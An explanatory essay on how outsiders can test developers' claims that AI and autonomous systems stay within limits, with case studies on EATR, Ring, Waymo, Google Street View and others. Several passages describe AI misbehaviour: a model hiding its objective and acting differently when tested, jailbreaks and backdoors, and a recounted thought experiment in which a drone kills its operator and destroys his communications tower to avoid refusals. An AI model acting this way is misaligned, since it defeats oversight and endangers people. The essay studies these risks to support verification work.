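# How outsiders can verify developers' claims that an AI or autonomous system stays within limits

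## What a limit claim says and what can enforce the limit

Developers of robots, cameras, chatbots, driverless cars and weapons often tell the public what their systems will not do. They may say that a speaker listens only after its wake word, that a delivery robot cannot go faster than a brisk walk, or that a chatbot will not explain how to make a nerve agent. Each of these is a *limit claim*, a developer's statement that a system does only certain things or cannot do a certain thing. To check a limit claim, an outsider needs to know its *forbidden event*, the observable event that would show the claim to be false. An *outsider* is anyone who neither works for the developer nor relies on it to decide whether the claim is true, such as a journalist, researcher, regulator or independent auditor.

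Much current work on checking developers' claims goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* by Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020). They asked AI developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can show to be more or less likely to be true. This standard is looser than formal verification, which seeks a mathematical proof. They also warned that many claims about AI are too vague for anyone to assess with public information, and that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

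The claim that a microwave oven will not run with its door open is a limit claim that nearly everybody relies on. In the United States, *Performance Standards for Microwave and Radio Frequency Emitting Products*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires at least two safety interlocks, devices that stop the microwaves whenever someone could reach into the oven. At least one interlock must be out of reach of any part of the human body and of any straight object 10 centimetres long. No single failed part may disable all the interlocks, and if a required interlock fails, a monitor must shut the oven down until someone repairs it. The rule allows some leakage, but five centimetres from the surface it may not exceed 1 milliwatt per square centimetre before sale, or 5 afterwards. A person with a meter can check whether an oven meets these leakage limits.

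### One breach refutes "never"; clean tests do not prove it

The oven's limit has failed in practice. In *Incident of Open Door Microwave Oven Operation Caused by a Loose Connector*, a letter from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to all oven makers, Robert Britain described an oven in which a bare connector had slipped off its terminal, touched the next one and welded itself there. The new electrical path bypassed every interlock, and the oven ran with its door open. This one case refutes the claim that ovens of that design cannot run with the door open. The manufacturer then examined more than 2,500 unsold ovens, and the FDA concluded that the incident was isolated. That inspection supports only the weaker claim that the fault is rare.

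The philosopher Karl Popper built an account of science on this asymmetry. In the standard example, one black swan refutes "all swans are white", while no number of white swans can conclusively verify it (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Karl Popper*). Edsger Dijkstra's *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970) makes the same point about software. Testing can be used to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show ...", because trying every possible computation of even a simple program might take the fastest machine millions of years, and a random sample covers a negligible fraction of them.

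The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception when the possible inputs are finite, because someone can then try them all. A four-digit lock has 10,000 possible codes, and a tester can enter every one. The result holds only if the lock responds to the code alone, and not also to the time of day or the previous attempt. Nobody can list everything a person might type to a chatbot or everything that might step in front of a self-driving car.

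Refuting a claim is less straightforward in practice than in logic. Dijkstra complained that programmers dismissed failures as very special cases. Popper accepted excuses of this sort only if they led to a new prediction that could fail. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it had to be, and found Neptune. "Isolated incident" passed the same test in the oven case, because checking the 2,500 ovens could have revealed the same fault in others. A developer who calls a breach an edge case but offers nothing further to check fails the test. People can also honestly disagree about whether a breach happened, since instruments and witnesses err, so an outsider should record it in enough detail for someone else to repeat it.

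The asymmetry applies to claims worded with "never" or "cannot". If a developer instead claims fewer than one failure in a million trips, one failure does not refute the claim, and the argument is then about how many failures occurred in how many trips.

### Five things that can hold a limit in place

Suppose a company says its home robot does not record conversations. This claim could be true for five different reasons, and a check that works for one may be useless for another.

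| What enforces the limit | In the robot | Who or what could break it | How easily it changes | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An absent part | It has no microphone | Anyone who fits one, in the factory or later | Only with new hardware in each unit | Opened units, parts lists |
| A separate component that blocks the act | A switch cuts the microphone's power | Bad assembly, bad repair, tampering, wear | With a repair, or an update if the blocker is software | Wiring or code, tests of the blocker alone, deliberately induced faults |
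| Behaviour learned in training | A model has learned to discard private speech | An unusual input, or the developer by retraining | With any new version of the model | Breach rates over many trials, study of the model's inside |
| A rule or contract | The privacy policy forbids recording | Staff, contractors or the company itself | By amendment or waiver | The text, access logs, past enforcement |
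| The developer's intention | The company says it has no plans to record | The company, by changing its mind | At any moment, without notice | Past conduct, incentives |

A limit is easiest for an outsider to verify when it is enforced by leaving out a part, such as a microphone. A software update cannot install a microphone, and a robot has a finite number of parts to inspect. However, "has no microphone" is a weaker claim than "cannot pick up sound" if another sensor could do so. Inspecting one robot also provides evidence about others only to the extent that the factory built them alike.

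The *enforcing component* is the part that stops the forbidden event. When it is a separate device, it can fail, as the FDA's letters to microwave oven makers show. The FDA's *Open Door Operation of Microwave Ovens as a Result of Oven Miswiring* (1980) describes three ovens in consumers' hands that ran with the door open because someone had wired them wrongly during assembly. Britain reported that on a few models a repairer could set a safety switch so that it no longer protected anyone, and that the agency had found faulty ovens after bad servicing even where the maker had published correct instructions.

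Edwin Miller of the FDA described a laboratory worker who had used a household oven to heat corrosive chemicals. The fumes got into the switches. A spring in the first interlock fractured, a contact in the second came away, and the monitor that should have caught both failures had turned brittle. The oven had three safeguards, but one cause disabled them all. An outsider who hears that a system has several layers of protection should ask what could disable every layer together. The maker could fairly reply that the oven was meant for food. A limit claim holds under some conditions of use, and it is hard to test fairly if it doesn't state them.

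A great advantage of a separate component is that people can test it by itself. Britain asked manufacturers to check every oven after its last assembly or repair, first to see that it stopped when the door opened and then to see that it would not restart. Outsiders are worse off with the AI counterpart, a filter that screens a chatbot's answers before the user sees them. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, note that someone who can only send queries cannot study such a filter apart from the model behind it. When the chatbot refuses, the tester does not know whether the filter or the model refused, or what would happen if the developer removed the filter.

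Rules and contracts constrain people, and they hold as long as somebody can detect a breach and punish it. Even that is doubtful between states. Brundage and colleagues observed in 2020 that no outside authority forces compliance in arms control, and that governments generally rely on the threat that others will respond in kind. They also point out that a company's ethics principles do not bind it. Their list of typical developer claims ranges from a promise to follow stated protocols for using data, which an auditor could compare with access records, to a promise to act in line with society's interests, for which it is hard to name any forbidden event.

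A statement of intention alone is the weakest support for a limit claim. Even a later breach does not show that the statement was false, because the company may have meant it at the time. A maker can accurately say that a robot without a microphone "cannot" listen, but if the maker has merely decided to leave the microphone off, the accurate wording is "does not, at present".

### Why a learned limit differs from a programmed one

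One line of code can cap a robot's speed by replacing any requested speed above the maximum with the maximum. A reader can see that the line covers every request, because a request is either above the maximum or it isn't. Dijkstra gave a similar example, an instruction that flips the sign of a number if the number is negative. The description "replace x by its absolute value" is correct in both cases, and the reader can establish this by reasoning about two cases instead of testing billions of numbers. He concluded in *Structured programming* that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program's text.

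He also knew that the reasoning grows too long for most programs as people actually write them, so he wanted programmers to write in a way that kept it short. A proof about the program's text doesn't cover the rest of the machine. If the speedometer reads low, the capped robot will go too fast even if every line of its code is correct.

A chatbot's refusals usually have no such line behind them. Its model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs look right on many examples. Training may make the model refuse to explain nerve agents, but the finished file contains no instruction forbidding it to, so an outsider has no rule to read and reason about. An outsider can instead test the model and count how often it breaks the limit. If 3 of 10,000 dangerous requests get a real answer, the breach rate is 0.03 per cent. If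 none do, the tester can rule out only rates above a bound that depends on the number of trials. A filter that is itself a trained model also has a breach rate, even though it is a separate component.

The rate also applies only to the requests the tester chose. Casper and colleagues stress that there are too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers rely on rules of thumb about which ones matter. Such tests have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its refusals, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model. A malicious user will look for the few requests that work and reuse them, so the average over the tester's requests may not predict how often he succeeds.

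For some claims, even a very long run of trials would not help. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) accepts that tests of behaviour can show that a model has an ability, and can put bounds on bias or on specified kinds of error. But it argues that they cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. This is not an experimental result, but the argument requires only that a model could behave differently when it recognises a test, and the paper cites research in which models did tell tests from real use. Seth and Sankarapu also do not think that studying a model's internals can yet settle the matter alone. Outsiders can therefore test a learned limit such as "refuses these kinds of request at least 99.9 per cent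 of the time", but they cannot settle by testing whether a model "has no aims of its own".

### Tests, inspections, audits and the two meanings of "attestation"

A *black-box test* uses only a system's inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on access in AI auditing, ranks black-box access as the weakest form of access to a trained model but also the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system. A *white-box inspection* examines the design, code, model weights or hardware. It can show whether a part is absent, or whether a separate component blocks the act. Outsiders have to use documents, access logs and past conduct to judge whether a company will keep to its rules or stated intentions, because white-box inspection cannot show this.

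An *audit* is an examination by an independent party, with access to non-public information, that ends in a stated conclusion. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for such audits of the developers of the most capable AI systems. They warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks because the systems keep changing.

Auditors and engineers use "attestation" to mean different things. In accounting, it is a professional's signed report on something another party is responsible for. The PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, a standard from the US body that oversees public companies' auditors, lets such a report cover physical facts, systems or conduct, including compliance with the law. It also directs accountants to decline the work if the criteria are so vague that competent people could not ordinarily get reasonably consistent measurements.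 Many limit claims, as companies first word them, would fail this test.

In computing, attestation is a message from a machine about its own state. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes three roles. A device produces evidence about its state, a verifier appraises that evidence, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the device. In hardware attestation, a component signs the evidence cryptographically, and the message can identify the software that a distant server has loaded. It does not show whether that software is any good, and the signature is just as valid if the software records conversations. An accountant's report on a company's privacy procedures does not show a customer which software the server loaded on a given day.

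## What companies said after press scares, and what was later found

Companies often rush out claims about a system's limits because a news story has just frightened people. These corrections can answer the story accurately without establishing what the system can do. Both stories and corrections have turned out to be wrong. Outsiders usually learn more by examining each claim in a correction than by deciding which side sounds more sensible.

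### EATR, the "strictly vegetarian" robot

The Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot, or EATR, was a project of Robotic Technology Inc., a small Maryland company, funded by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The robot was meant to gather plant matter and burn it on board so that it could go on long missions without refuelling. The company's project overview, *EATR*, describes a modified military truck with a robotic arm whose hand could operate a circular saw.

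On 7 July 2009 the company's partner, the Florida engine maker Cyclone Power Technologies, announced that it had finished a first stage of the work. The announcement used the word "biomass", which bloggers took to include battlefield corpses. According to HeraldNet's *Web rumors of flesh-eating robot test PR mettle*, Fox News, Fast Company and CNET repeated the speculation without first asking either company. Jordan's *Company Says No 'Flesh-Eating' Ground Drones* quoted headlines including "Dawn of the corpse-eating robots?"

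DARPA wanted the public record corrected, and on 16 July Cyclone Power Technologies said in a second release, "This robot is strictly vegetarian." The company also gave several reasons to believe this, some much stronger than others.

The release first says the engine "runs on fuel no scarier than twigs, grass clippings and wood chips". That describes the fuel the makers intended without establishing what the furnace couldn't burn, and the company profile at the foot of the same release says that Cyclone's engine can run "on virtually any fuel". Both statements can be true, because the fire sits outside the cylinders and heats water into steam, so almost anything that burns hot enough will work. Popular Science's *Darpa's Self-Feeding Sentry Robot is Not a Man-Eater, Company Protests* pointed out that the release did not rule out a biomass furnace consuming animal matter or dead bodies.

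Cyclone's chief executive, Harry Schoell, gave HeraldNet a better physical argument. He said that a human body is essentially a sack of water and that burning one is "not even efficient". This is a good reason why nobody would design a robot to burn bodies, but it would not prevent a robot from burning one by mistake.

The present tense in "runs on" also overstated the progress made. Renewable Carbon's *Peaceful Diet* reports that in the first stage, Cyclone had joined a small biomass furnace to a steam generator and made enough steam to power a 16-horsepower engine. The next step was to attach the engine. Robotic Technology had paid Cyclone $50,000 in all.

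A second reason in the release is that the robot "is designed to forage" for plant-based items. This is the only part of the release that points to sensors and software that would enforce the limit by picking out plants and leaving everything else alone. Robert Finkelstein, the president of Robotic Technology, was firmer in Fox News' *Biomass-Eating Military Robot Is a Vegetarian, Company Says*. "If it's not on the menu, it's not going to eat it," he said, explaining that different materials have different "signatures".

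But the component did not exist yet. Later that month, Finkelstein told Scientific American (*Biomass-Fueled Robot to Chow Down On Veggies, Not People, Makers Insist*) that his company was still considering which sensors it needed, including optical, laser, infrared and acoustic ones. He expected to have the algorithms "within the next few months".

The overview from Robotic Technology Inc. raises two further doubts about the limits on what the robot would use as fuel. First, the company planned to show that the robot could tell wood, grass or paper from rocks, metal or glass. Neither list includes animals, understandably, because the engineering problem was to separate fuel from things that don't burn. But flesh is organic matter, and a system built to reject rocks might not reject it. Second, the overview describes a robot that comes across a dumpster, learns that dumpsters hold paper and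 other combustible material, and starts to seek them out. This was an example of what the control software might one day support, not part of the planned demonstration, but a robot that could add fuel sources this way would not be limited to the ones it started with.

The release also cites Article 15 of the Geneva Conventions and calls desecrating the dead a war crime. Opinio Juris' *Don't Worry, the Biomass-Eating Robot Will be Vegetarian* (2009), a post on an international-law blog, described this as probably the first press release about robots to cite the article. It also recalled a 1946 case in which a US military commission convicted a Japanese general of preventing an honourable burial because he had eaten parts of prisoners' bodies. The prohibition is therefore real, but courts have punished people only after they broke it. It is also narrower than the claim that the robot is vegetarian,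 because it protects only human dead, and a robot could burn a sheep's carcass without breaking it.

The remaining assurances are about intentions. The companies and DARPA did not "sanction" desecration. Schoell said that feeding on people "is not our mission", and there is no reason to doubt him.

Later reports show the project moving forward without anyone publishing a check of the claim. In March 2010 Cyclone delivered a complete engine system, able to generate up to 10 kilowatts of electricity, to the University of Maryland, where Robotic Technology was to join it to the robot. Engadget's *EATR's engine officially complete, and this robot's one step closer to reality* (2010) said that EATR would harvest only plant matter, citing the makers' own clarification. By December 2010 the list of things to reject also included animal matter. Scientific American's *A Wandering, Plant-Eating Robot*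 described software that visually separated wood chips and leaves from "rocks, animal matter and metal". The robot was then on a stationary test platform, and Finkelstein expected a mobile version in 2012. The article describes no trial in which someone put meat among the wood chips and recorded what the arm picked up, and it gives no error rate. Years later, Gizmodo's *Remember EATR, the Military Robot That Was Supposed to Eat Humans?* concluded that the plans had apparently been scrapped.

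The press was wrong about EATR. Nobody planned a corpse-eating robot, and in July 2009 the project had no robot that could eat anything. The companies' claim that the robot was "strictly vegetarian" also went beyond what they knew. They could accurately have said that they intended it to collect only plants but had not yet chosen the sensors that would make it do so.

### Ring's Search Party, today and later

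EATR was unfinished when its makers described it, but Ring, the Amazon company that sells doorbell cameras, was describing a feature already in use in American neighbourhoods. Ring launched the feature, Search Party, in October 2025. GeekWire's *What Ring's Search Party actually does* explains that when somebody reports a lost dog in Ring's app, AI scans the saved footage of nearby outdoor cameras for a match. If footage from a camera matches, its owner gets an alert and decides whether to share the clip. The search expires after a few hours unless someone renews it. Ring turned the feature on by default, so owners who don't want it have to opt out.

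On 8 February 2026 Ring advertised Search Party during the Super Bowl, to an audience of nearly 125 million. Many viewers asked whether a network that can look for a dog could also look for a person. According to Janjevic (2026), in *Ring cuts surveillance firm ties amid Super bowl ad outcry*, Ring's spokesperson, Emma Daniels, told the technology site The Verge that Search Party was "not capable of processing human biometrics", meaning bodily measurements that can identify someone, such as the geometry of a face. When The Verge pressed her about tracking people, she said that the features "are not capable of that today". She added that Ring does not comment on its road maps, but that she had "no knowledge or indication that we're building features like that".

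Her first statement, about ability, is the strongest. The word "today" limits the claim to the present. Her last remark covers only what one spokesperson knows, so it would still be true if another team at Ring had started such work without telling her.

Ring has worded the claim differently elsewhere. The Q&A on Ring's *Be a hero in your neighborhood* states that Search Party "does not use AI to identify pet owners or people", and GeekWire reported the company's position as "not designed to process human biometrics". These wordings would be false under different conditions. One recorded case of Search Party identifying a person would refute "does not", but it would not refute "not designed to", because Ring could call it a malfunction. "Not capable" could be false even if no such case had ever occurred.

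Ring came closest to explaining what makes the strong version true when it told TechRadar that the feature uses "detection technology built specifically for that purpose" (*Ring says its leaked plan to 'zero out crime in neighborhoods'*). If this means a model that Ring trained only to compare dogs, the limit comes from the model's training, and Ring could lift it by supplying a different model, since the cameras already record people.

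Ring already has a feature that recognises people. Familiar Faces lets a camera's owner name visitors and receive alerts when they appear. Biometric Update's *Ring faces new scrutiny as lawmaker warns of biometric surveillance crisis* gives the example "Emma at Front Door". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, has pointed out that the feature, once on, scans the face of everyone who approaches the camera. After the Super Bowl advertisement, EFF said it "doesn't take much to imagine" Ring combining face recognition with neighbourhood searches. This is a prediction and does not contradict what Daniels said about the present.

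Daniels had answered written questions from EFF about Familiar Faces in late 2025, and EFF (2025) published the exchange. EFF asked whether Amazon could promise that the feature would always stay off by default. Ring answered that customers "have control over whether they want to turn on familiar faces", which is true of the present but does not promise that the default will stay the same. When asked the greatest distance at which the system could recognise a face, Ring described where people usually stand when they come to a door and gave no figure. Other answers were specific enough that they could be proved wrong. Ring said that it does not use the biometric data to train models, and that the system deletes an unnamed visitor's profile if the visitor does not reappear within the customer's video storage period, which runs from 30 to 180 days.

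EFF's most important question was whether Ring would have the technical capability, if police compelled it, to identify every camera that had detected a particular person's face. EFF also asked whether Amazon had discussed such a capability with law enforcement. Ring's entire answer to both was "No." Whether the first answer is accurate depends on what counts as a capability. Ring also said that it processes faces in the cloud, not on the device, and protects the data with "database isolation". If isolation means that no existing program can search every customer's profiles together, that answer is accurate today. It would stop being accurate if Ring wrote such a program, which would not require replacing any cameras.

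About ten days after the advertisement, 404 Media's *Leaked Email Suggests Ring Plans to Expand 'Search Party' Surveillance Beyond Dogs* reported on an email that Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, had sent to all staff in October 2025, soon after the launch. He called Search Party a foundation, "first for finding dogs", that would become one of the company's most important pieces of technology. He also wrote that one could now see a future in which Ring was able to "zero out crime in neighborhoods". Ring replied, in a statement published by TechRadar, that Siminoff was speaking broadly about the long-term potential of several features, that no single feature is designed to zero out crime, and that Search Party "does not process human biometrics or track people".

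The email is decent evidence of Siminoff's ambitions because he wrote it to employees before the controversy, when he had no scare to calm, although Ring says he writes such notes knowing that outsiders may see them. It is not evidence that a search for people exists, and the published passages don't mention faces. Ring's reply describes the feature only in the present tense, so it doesn't rule out such a search later.

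Reporters on both sides missed this distinction. Android Authority's *Ring pushes back after 'zero out crime' email sparks privacy fears* (2026) said Ring insisted the feature "isn't going to expand into human surveillance", but the words it quoted from Ring don't include that promise. Biometric Update's headline, *Ring expands Search Party function from lost dogs to broader surveillance*, stated the expansion as fact.

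Search Party now covers more than dogs. Ring's help page *Keeping your community safe with Search Party* lists wildfire detection under the same menu, with AI that watches for flames and smoke when a fire is near. Few people would mind this addition, but it shows how little has to change for the cameras to look for something new.

"Human biometrics" also covers less than most worried viewers had in mind. A clip that matches a lost dog will show whoever is holding the lead, and someone who recognises that person has located them without any software measuring a face. To limit misuse, Ring lets a search start only around the pet owner's home, makes the post visible to neighbours, and says it restricts access when it detects abuse. The company's record on such rules is mixed. EFF recalls that in 2023 Ring settled with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, which had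 found that employees and contractors could view and download customers' videos for their own purposes.

The dispute over Ring's Familiar Faces feature has reached the courts. *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent* (Hale, 2026) reported a class action in June 2026 over the collection of visitors' face data. *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit* (Kimery, 2026) reported that in September the companies asked the court to dismiss a suit over the feature, arguing among other things that the plaintiffs had not shown that the system processed their own faces. That argument may be legally sound, but it also shows how weak an outsider's position is when the forbidden event takes place on the company's servers. A visitor can see the camera but not whether Amazon's computers made a template of his face, and the records that would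 show this belong to the defendant.

### Two scares about things that had not happened

In June 2017 Mike Lewis, Denis Yarats and colleagues, most of them at Facebook's AI research lab, published *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper about teaching programs to haggle. Two programs had to agree on how to split a handful of books, hats and balls by exchanging typed messages. Each had its own private point values for the items. The researchers first trained a model to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then had it practise against another copy and rewarded it for the points it won.

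When both copies of the program kept learning, their messages drifted away from English because the reward depended on the deal, not the grammar. One program kept repeating "to me". According to the paper, the researchers held one copy fixed during practice because they wanted programs that could negotiate with people.

By the end of July, news sites were reporting that Facebook had shut down an AI that had invented its own language, and some implied that the researchers had panicked. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, objected publicly that changing the parameters of an experiment is not the same as shutting down an AI. He added that researchers had spent decades studying languages invented by such programs.

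An outsider had good grounds to believe him. The paper had explained the change weeks before the scare, when its authors had no alarming story to play down. Facebook had also released the code, so other researchers could run the experiment and watch the drift themselves. The design showed that the programs could only produce words and a proposed division of the items. The press added the alarm, but the language drift was real, and Facebook's own announcement in June had said that the agents developed their own language for negotiating.

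The US Air Force's "rogue drone" story had less basis in fact. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led the service's AI testing and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's published summary, he described a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator had the final say over each strike. In his account, the drone killed the operator because the operator sometimes refused a strike. After its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to give orders.

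News outlets around the world ran the story in early June. Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek said the service had conducted no such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. The society added his correction to its summary.

In this case the press had quoted a senior officer speaking about his own field, who would normally be a respectable source. But no report, footage or second witness supported his account, so once he withdrew it, outsiders could say that there was no evidence for the event, but not much more. Independently proving that no such simulation ever took place would require someone to search the Air Force's records, including secret ones.

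Hamilton's correction was also narrower than many readers assumed. He said the Air Force had never run the experiment, but he stood by his warning. He said the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. Nobody in the exchange claimed that an AI-controlled drone could not turn on its operator.

### The denial that Google had to withdraw

Google's Street View cars photographed roads for its online maps. They also recorded the Wi-Fi networks they passed, because phones can use nearby networks to work out their location. In April 2010, German data-protection officials objected to the recording. Peter Fleischer, Google's privacy counsel, replied on 27 April on the company's European policy blog. He wrote that the cars collected the names of networks and the hardware addresses of routers, but that Google did not collect or store "payload data", the content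 people send over a network.

This claim about limits was better than most because it named a kind of data, and anyone who could read the cars' disks could check whether that data was there. Hamburg's data protection authority requested an audit of what the cars had collected.

On 14 May Alan Eustace, a senior Google engineer, announced that the company had re-examined its data because of the request and that its April statement was incorrect. The cars had been recording fragments of payload from networks without passwords, in more than 30 countries. Eustace called it a mistake. He said an engineer had written the code in 2006 for an experiment, and the Street View project had later adopted it although its leaders did not want the payload. He also argued that the fragments were small, because the cars kept moving and their equipment changed channels about five times a second.

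Google hired a consulting firm, Stroz Friedberg, to read the program. The firm found that the code discarded the content of encrypted traffic and wrote the content of unencrypted traffic to disk. The software therefore did contain a programmed limit, which a reader could check line by line, but not the one in Fleischer's post. A later admission from Eustace also weakened the reassurance about fragments. In October 2010, after regulators in several countries had inspected the data, he acknowledged that it included some entire emails and passwords.

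In 2012, the US Federal Communications Commission published findings that further weakened Google's claim that the collection was an accident. It found that the engineer had intended to collect the payload, described this in a design document that went to the Street View team, and told colleagues about it. Team members said they had not read the document closely or did not recall it. The commission fined Google $25,000 for obstructing the inquiry, but did not find that the collection had broken the law it enforces.

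None of this shows that Fleischer lied. He may well have reported what the project's managers believed, and perhaps none of them had looked at the code or the disks before he wrote. His denial described what Google meant the software to do, though it sounded like a description of the software itself. Outsiders could not tell the difference from the text, and it emerged only after a regulator asked for the data.

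### Who checked, and what they found

Of these challenges, only Hamburg's involved an official body requesting the material that could prove the company wrong, and it led to the only outright retraction by a company. Five famous cases can't show how often corrections are false, but they suggest that an unchecked correction should be treated as a statement of what the company believes or intends.

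| Claim | Kind of enforcement | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EATR is "strictly vegetarian" (2009) | Planned sensors and software, the law, the makers' intention | Reporters, by interviewing the maker | No plan to burn corpses came to light; the sorting software did not exist when the companies made the claim, and the project apparently ended |
| Ring's Search Party is "not capable of processing human biometrics" (2026) | Apparently a model built to match dogs, plus Ring's rules | Ring cited no outside check; a leaked email showed wider ambitions | Unrefuted for the present; open for the future |
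| Facebook did not shut down its chatbots in alarm (2017) | Design of the experiment, with one program held fixed | Anyone could read the earlier paper and run the code | The denial was right; the drift from English was real |
| The Air Force ran no simulation in which a drone killed its operator (2023) | None; the claim is about a past event | The only source withdrew his account | No evidence for the event; the hazard remains plausible to the man who described it |
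| Google's Street View cars do not collect payload data (2010) | The managers' intention, which the code did not carry out | Hamburg's regulator asked for an audit; a consulting firm read the code; other regulators inspected data | The denial was false, and Google withdrew it within three weeks |

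## Turning a public statement into something that can be tested

Most public statements are harder to check than Google's denial about payload data. Before testing a claim that a system stays within limits, an outsider usually has to reword it and specify seven details. The table shows this for an invented company's claim that its delivery robot "cannot go faster than a brisk walk".

| What to write down | For the delivery robot |
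|---|---|
| System and version | Model B robots running software 4.2 |
| Conditions of use | Pavements with slopes up to 8 per cent, any weather, up to 20 kg of cargo, nobody pushing |
| Forbidden event | A speed above 6 km/h for longer than half a second, measured from outside the robot |
| Permitted rate | None |
| Enforcing component | A speed cap in the motor controller |
| Assumptions | The wheel sensor reads correctly; no remote operator can lift the cap |
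| Evidence that would refute the claim | One radar recording of the forbidden event, under these conditions, that a second person can check |

If a claim doesn't include a version number, the company can answer any breach by saying it has since updated the software. The company can also define the conditions of use too narrowly. For example, if the robots work in a hilly city, a claim restricted to flat ground may be true but useless to residents.

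The forbidden event should be described precisely enough that an outsider can recognise it without asking the company, for example as "above 6 km/h" rather than "an unsafe speed".

The permitted rate needs a clear denominator, because the same number of failures can look rare or common depending on what it is divided by. Suppose a driverless car illegally passes one stopped school bus per million miles. If it meets only ten stopped buses in that distance, it gets one in ten wrong.

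Assumptions are the hardest entry to fill in because people often make them without noticing. It helps to ask what else must go right for the enforcing component to do its job.

Before any test, the outsider should send the rewritten claim to the developer and ask whether it accepts the wording. A developer that has agreed in advance to what would count as a breach will find it harder to dismiss one later as an edge case. If it objects to a word, the outsider learns which part of the claim it won't defend. The outsider should keep the original statement next to the new one, because it is easy to accidentally write a stricter claim than the developer made and then refute that instead.

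### How a safety case joins a claim to its evidence

One measurement may be enough to check a claim about the robot's speed, but a claim such as "this car is safe without a driver" depends on many things. For such broad claims, engineers write a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim rests on sub-claims that should together make it true, and each sub-claim has its own evidence, such as test results or maintenance records. A reader has to check whether the evidence supports each sub-claim and whether the main claim would follow if every sub-claim were true.

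AI developers have begun to borrow the method. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because models develop new and complex behaviour at each level of ability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

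A safety case can look complete but omit an assumption it depends on. Suppose a robotaxi company claims its cars can cope with junctions where the traffic lights have failed. Its sub-claims are that the car recognises a dead signal, that it consults a remote worker when unsure, and that the worker answers within seconds. The company could test each of these at a hundred junctions and get perfect results, but the argument would still depend on the unstated assumption that only a few cars will need help at the same time.

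In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights in part of San Francisco, and cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, added to the gridlock because their requests for help overwhelmed its remote staff. In *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2026) told senators that Waymo had planned for individual signals failing but had not considered somewhat wider failures. A federal advisory committee had warned of such trouble a year earlier. Smith credits Waymo with explaining publicly what went wrong and what it was changing. He is less impressed by its phrase "an event of this magnitude", since the outage affected one part of one city, and he points out that a large earthquake would be far worse.

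Evidence can also mislead when someone cuts it short. Smith recalls that after a 2023 crash, the robotaxi company Cruise showed regulators and some journalists a video of a hit-and-run driver striking a pedestrian. Cruise did not show or mention that its own car then dragged her about 20 feet. The video was genuine, so checking only its authenticity would have missed the problem, which is why outsiders need to ask for the whole recording.

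### What Waymo said about its remote staff

At a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Waymo revealed that some of the people who help its cars remotely work in the Philippines. Politicians asked whether the cars were really driving themselves. Waymo answered on 17 February in a letter to Senator Edward Markey and a blog post, *Advice, not control* (2026). "Waymo's service does not rely on remote drivers," the company wrote in the post. It said remote staff respond to specific requests from the car and give advice "which the system can decide to use or reject". These statements make three claims, and each needs its own forbidden event, meaning something that would not happen if the claim were true.

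*Staff do not steer.* The forbidden event is a remote command that moves a car on a public road. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) describes an exception in Waymo's letter. Members of a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents can prompt a stopped car to creep forward a short distance at 2 mph to get it out of a traffic lane. Waymo told Markey that nobody had done this outside training. Staff are therefore able to move a car, even if they have never done so on a public road. A rule about who may use the function and when keeps the exception rare, and an outsider would need the command logs to check whether staff have followed it.

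Other companies set different limits.Mr. Markey wrote to seven of them, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports their answers. Tesla told the senator that its staff can take over a car and drive it remotely at up to 10 mph. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its design does not allow remote operation, and May Mobility wrote that its agents have "zero direct access to controls". An inspector could test Aurora's and May Mobility's statements by looking for any connection through which remote staff could control the steering and brakes. Tesla says it has such a connection, so an inspector there would instead check the 10 mph cap and how often staff use the function.

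*Advice comes only on request.* The forbidden event is advice sent without a prior request from the car. Only the logs can settle whether this happens, but there is a rough check on the bigger suspicion that people are secretly driving the cars, though it relies on Waymo's own figures. Waymo says it has about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 cars that give more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, which is less than two minutes per ride, even if nobody is ever idle and each agent deals with one car at a time. That is too little time for a person to drive every car, but enough for several short interventions in every ride.

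In his 14 questions, Markey asked for figures that would narrow this down, namely how many remote sessions took place per mile or per trip, and in what share of them a person's input changed the car's plan. None of the seven companies disclosed how often its staff intervene. Aurora said the frequency "varies". May Mobility objected that its rate changes constantly as the technology improves, and that companies count sessions differently, so the numbers could mislead. The objection about counting is reasonable for comparisons between companies, but a company could publish its definition along with its number.

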